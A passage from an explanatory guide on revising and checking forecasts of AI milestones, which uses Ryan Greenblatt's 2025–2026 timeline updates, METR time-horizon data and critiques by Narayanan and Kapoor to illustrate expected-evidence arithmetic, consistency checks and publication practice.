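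She also has to check whether she has already fixed the mistake. Todd says he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If her ten forecasts were too low because she assumed time horizons double every seven months, and her model now uses four months, adding a further correction would count the same misses twice.

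## Revising, checking and publishing the number

A forecast of the software milestone starts to go out of date once published, because new models come out, tests become unreliable and the deadline gets closer. If the forecaster waits to see each event before deciding how to react, she can always find a reason to leave her number alone or to follow current opinion. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand how each likely result would change the forecast.

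### Saying in advance what a result would mean

In an earlier example, the forecaster starts at 20%. She plans to move to 40% if a commercially available system completes half of a secret set of 20-hour software tasks by the end of 2027, and to 7% if none does.

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted the model's 50% time horizon from METR's faster recent trend in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (Greenblatt, 2025). OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the trend implied one doubling in the four months since its release, to 3 hours. He expected GPT-5 to fall slightly short of the trend, so his median was 2.75 hours. A horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would be a sign of fast progress in 2025 and a reason to expect more. A result below the trend would strengthen the case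 against fast progress.

METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which is below the trend. But Greenblatt had warned that 2 hours and 3 hours are hard to tell apart, and a reader pointed out that excluding spurious failures raised the figure to 2 hours 41 minutes. The result ruled out the very fast case but settled little else. An advance statement of how a result will change the forecast should therefore include a middle range of results that hardly change it.

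The forecast also needs a date for judging it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt says he would call Anthropic's prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't do any of the kinds of work it covers. He expects the automation of AI research to be the easiest of these to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

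### Why expected changes average to zero

The 40% and the 7% in the example have to average out at 20%. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, the milestone comes in time in 200. A system passes the 20-hour test in 400 worlds, and 160 of those reach the milestone, which is 40%. No system passes in the other 600, and 40 of those reach it, which is 6.7%. The test sorts the worlds into two groups without changing the total of 200:

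0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7% = 20%

Someone who would raise her forecast after a pass must lower it after a failure. If she thinks a pass is 40% likely, and would go to 40% after a pass but stay at 20% after a failure, her forecast today should already be 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%.

The same reasoning limits how much a forecast should move in total. If each change averages zero regardless of earlier changes, the squared changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to the variance of the outcome. For a starting probability p, that variance is p × (1 − p), so a forecaster who starts at 20% has an expected total of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each move between 20% and 40% adds 0.04, so four moves reach that total while the question is still open. This can happen once by chance, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the expected total is overreacting to news.

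### Lowering the forecast as time passes

When part of the period has gone by without the milestone, the forecaster should remove the probability she had given to that part:

new probability = (original probability by the deadline − original probability by today) / (1 − original probability by today)

The table applies this to an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, that the milestone has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028. One version keeps the monthly chance constant, while the other assigns 2% to 2026, 6% to 2027 and 12% to 2028.

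| Date, with no milestone yet | Constant monthly chance | Most of the chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 20% | 20% |
| Start of 2027 | 14% | 18% |
| Start of 2028 | 7% | 13% |

Most AI forecasts look like the right-hand column, so an uneventful first year is only weak evidence against them. New evidence can also outweigh the passing of time. But a forecaster who learns nothing new and still says 20% in 2028 has in effect raised her forecast. People who say "about three years away" every year avoid the correction because they push their deadline back each time.

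### Greenblatt's update of August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress that year was quite plausible, for example a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the horizon had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress was only a little faster than before, and the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by a return to the older pace.

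He changed his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development (R&D) as follows. The middle row is the difference between his figures for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033.

| When full automation arrives | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The odds for 2029 fell from 0.33 to 0.18, so he treated the year's evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. The passing of time explains almost none of this drop. Even if he had given an illustrative 1% chance to the milestone arriving in the months that had passed, ruling them out would only have lowered his probability from 25% to 24%.

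His view of the later period barely changed. If automation has not arrived by 2029, the January figures imply a 25/75 = 33% chance that it arrives in the following four years, and the August figures imply 30/85 = 35%. He considered raising the 2033 figure because another year on trend made the trend easier to trust, but decided that the lack of unusually fast progress mattered more.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. He replied in the comments at Redwood Research that most of his timeline update did not come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up the year. Another reader, commenting on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, raised the more serious worry that everyone was relying on METR's time horizons, which are only one data set.

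The rule about averages gives a further check. If Greenblatt had thought in January that there was a one-in-four chance of a very fast year (again an invented figure), then dropping from 25% to 15% without one implies that he should have been prepared to rise to 55% with one. If he would have risen only to 30%, then either he thought the chance of a very fast year was two in three, or his original 25% forecast was too high.

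In April 2026 he reversed the whole cut, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong new models. The doubling time for 2025 was also about three and a half months, much shorter than the 170 days he had predicted for the next two years. He admitted to Redwood Research's readers that he had also underestimated the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times the horizon on METR's tasks, and it now looked about 20 times as long. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose to perhaps 26%.

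In 15 months he went from 25% to 15% and then up to 26%. The squared changes add up to 0.02, well within the allowance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, so they show no sign of overreaction. In hindsight the August cut was in the wrong direction, but that doesn't make it unreasonable given the evidence he had.

### Do the numbers fit together?

A forecaster can check a set of forecasts for contradictions before any of them resolves. The simplest check is that the probability never falls as the deadline moves later. It also helps to check how much the probability rises between dates. If a forecaster gives 30% by 2028 and 31% by 2032, she is saying that if the milestone hasn't come by 2028, it will almost certainly not come in the next four years, and she should have a reason for that.

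A harder milestone also can't be more probable than an easier one that it implies. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave 30% to "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028, meaning that a company would rather lose all the humans in its AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave 26% to full automation, where losing the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Full automation implies parity, so these probabilities are in the right order. Parity in turn nearly implies the Automated Coder, because if AI is worth more than all the researchers and programmers together, it is very probably worth more than the programmers alone. Greenblatt was therefore consistent in thinking the Automated Coder more likely than parity by every date, though a reader questioned this in the mistaken belief that the Automated Coder should come later.

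The gap between two milestones' median dates can differ from the median time between them, which makes medians easy to misuse. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and for AI that outperforms top human experts are about 3.5 years apart, yet his median for the time between the two events is about 1.75 years, assuming that parity comes before 2035. Suppose the wait for the first milestone is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years, and the further wait for the second has the same odds, independently. Each wait has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, with a median of 10. The median dates are then 8 years apart, although the median wait between the milestones is 2 years, because a long delay at either stage makes the total long.

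If a forecaster publishes a probability for each step in her argument, readers can multiply the probabilities and check the result against her final number. In August 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would have an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even if that happened, he thought full automation by 2029 was unlikely. If "unlikely" means 40%, this route provides 10 of the 15 percentage points he gave to full automation by 2029. The other five must come from cases where AI reaches that success rate only during 2028 and then automates the rest within months. A breakthrough could make this possible, but five points is a lot for such a narrow path, and a reader could fairly ask him about it.

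The last check is to publish forecasts on related questions that will resolve soon. For example, the forecaster gives the 20-hour test a 40% chance and has said how either result would affect her main forecast. Short-term forecasts exposed Greenblatt's error about easily checked tasks more than two years before his main forecast resolves.

### Ten questions about somebody else's number

| Question | Sign of a fault |
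|---|---|
| Could two strangers agree on whether the milestone was reached? | The forecast is about "AGI", with no test, judge or deadline |
| Do the criteria match the claim? | The title is grand but the test is narrow |
| Does the number depend on a condition? | An "if" appears in the text but not in the headline |
| What was the base rate? | The account starts with the latest news, or with an unexplained 50% |
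| Would the evidence look different if the milestone were far away? | The forecaster relies on things she would expect to see anyway, such as record spending |
| Did she count anything twice? | Several reasons go back to one model or one METR chart |
| Did she look for contrary evidence? | Every item points the same way |
| How much depends on her choices? | There is no range, or it covers only the weights |
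| What result in the next year would lower the number? | She can't name one |
| Has she faced a test on similar questions? | Her record covers elections, or lists only successes |

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a good practice case. A Metaculus forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 stood at 96%, with more than 1,300 forecasters. It passes the first question in the table, because the criteria are graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but it fails the second. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think the definition is so watered down that it means little for policy, since exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

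### What to publish

A reader can answer most of the ten questions only if the forecaster publishes how she reached her number. The next table shows an example for the software milestone, with invented numbers. Its three ratios come from the earlier example of grouped evidence.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | The full wording, with both deadlines and the names of the judges |
| Base rate | 20%, from two sets of comparable past projects (30% and 10%) with equal weights |
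| Ability | Odds × 1.6, giving 29% |
| Money | Odds × 1.2, giving 32% |
| Opinion | Odds × 1.1, giving 35% |
| Range | 29% to 40%, if the weights on the two sets are 30/70 or 70/30 |
| Next test | 59% if a system passes the 20-hour test by the end of 2027, and 13% if none does |
| Log, 1 March 2027 | 35%, first published |
| Log, 1 January 2028 | 32%, because ten months have passed without the milestone |
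| Log, 15 January 2028 | 12%, because no system passed the 20-hour test |

The log should include corrections. Greenblatt first published a prediction of 3.5 hours for GPT-5's horizon because he thought o3's was 2 hours. When he found that o3's was 1.5 hours, he changed the prediction to 2.75 hours and noted the old figure and the reason for the change.

Old assumptions are as useful to readers as old probabilities. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a reader compared Greenblatt's new forecast with his August one. The reader calculated that, at the current pace, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had assumed in August. Yet his median for full automation was now two years earlier. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress. The reader could make this comparison only because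 the August post gave a doubling time as well as a probability.

Giving reasons for a forecast also helps readers see which kind of news would matter. In autumn 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43% probability to a milestone based on OpenAI's "automated research intern", which OpenAI said in September it had built. The main doubt was whether the announced system counts as "autonomous" under the question's rules, which another benchmark record would do little to settle.

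Forecasters don't need to round the final figure. Greenblatt says he often changes his numbers on reflection, but would probably forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. The published range is the best way to keep readers from mistaking a figure like 26% for a measurement.

### Should there be a single number at all?

Some people who have studied these forecasts would rather do without a single probability. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around point estimates. Military planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. An official given a 20% chance also learns little about whether a particular policy would change it, so the RAND review favours conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomacy.

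This advice works best for measures worth taking on any timeline. A government that needs experts who can test AI systems needs them whether the milestone comes in 2028 or 2040, and arguing over whether its probability is 20% or 35% would only delay hiring them. The advice helps less with measures that are useful on only one timeline. Planners also can't prepare for everything, and when they call one scenario "plausible" and drop another, they are making a rough probability judgement without writing it down.

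Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower objection, to using probabilities of human extinction from AI in public policy. They say a probability could be justified to a sceptic by past cases, by a theory or by the forecaster's judgement. But nothing comparable has happened before, and nobody has a theory that works as physics does for asteroid impacts. That leaves judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. They argue that a government owes people a justification if it restricts their freedom because of such a number, and that nobody can provide one.

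Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't help with very small probabilities. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to reliably show which is better.

That figure is so large partly because of the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. The conclusion still stands, because nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction, but it doesn't apply to less extreme probabilities. If events happen 20% of the time, about 170 independent questions are enough to separate a forecaster who says 20% from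 one who says 30%. That is still a lot, especially when one surprise can decide ten results at once, but it is feasible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They regard forecasts of AI milestones as more achievable and more meaningful than forecasts of extinction, and they think skill at forecasting milestones is some evidence of future skill. They also want every forecast to include the process and evidence behind it, and cite the 2022 tournament as a good example.

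The usual reply to critics of probabilities is that decisions imply them anyway. Suppose a ministry can spend $10 million now on a retraining scheme that will save $100 million if the milestone comes by 2028 and nothing if it doesn't (invented figures). The scheme is worth its cost if the probability is above 10%. A ministry that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never states one. A doctoral researcher whose email Marcus quotes in a post on AI risk starts from the same point, and works out the thresholds at which a decision would change before estimating any probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate, and that they can be used alongside scenarios.

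This reply is strongest for a milestone with clear criteria, a near deadline and a decision that depends on it. It proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because the ministry's choice shows only whether it puts the probability above or below 10%. The argument about scoring fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and people who weigh the possible harms differently may reject it without disagreeing about any forecast.

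Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risk, but promotes tools that let experts express their uncertainty in forms other than a probability. For the software milestone, a forecaster can do both by publishing the 35% probability with the range from 29% to 40% and a description of the scenarios in which the milestone is and is not reached.

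### When a forecast changes the event

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI affect its development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may also alarm regulators, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment. A forecast can also become a target that the industry works toward, as Moore's Law did.

A forecaster with a large audience should allow for this. Suppose the milestone has a 40% chance if nobody reads her forecast, and every 10 points of published probability lead governments to take steps that lower the chance by 2 points. If she publishes 40%, the chance drops to 32%, and her forecast is too high. The number that remains correct after publication satisfies

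p = 40% − 0.2p

which gives 33%. Investors can have the opposite effect. If the chance is 20% without readers, and every 10 published points attract enough money to add 5, the consistent forecast is 40%. All these effects are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Most forecasters can ignore them because their audience is small, but the head of an AI company who announces a date can't.

Forecasters should at least say which reactions their number includes. Greenblatt's April 2026 figures mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down but include ordinary regulation, and he adds that this may be a mistake. A low number that depends on a strong reaction is easy to misread. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gives the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid on course for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid is close to zero,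 but if they took that to mean they didn't need to deflect one, the forecast would be wrong.
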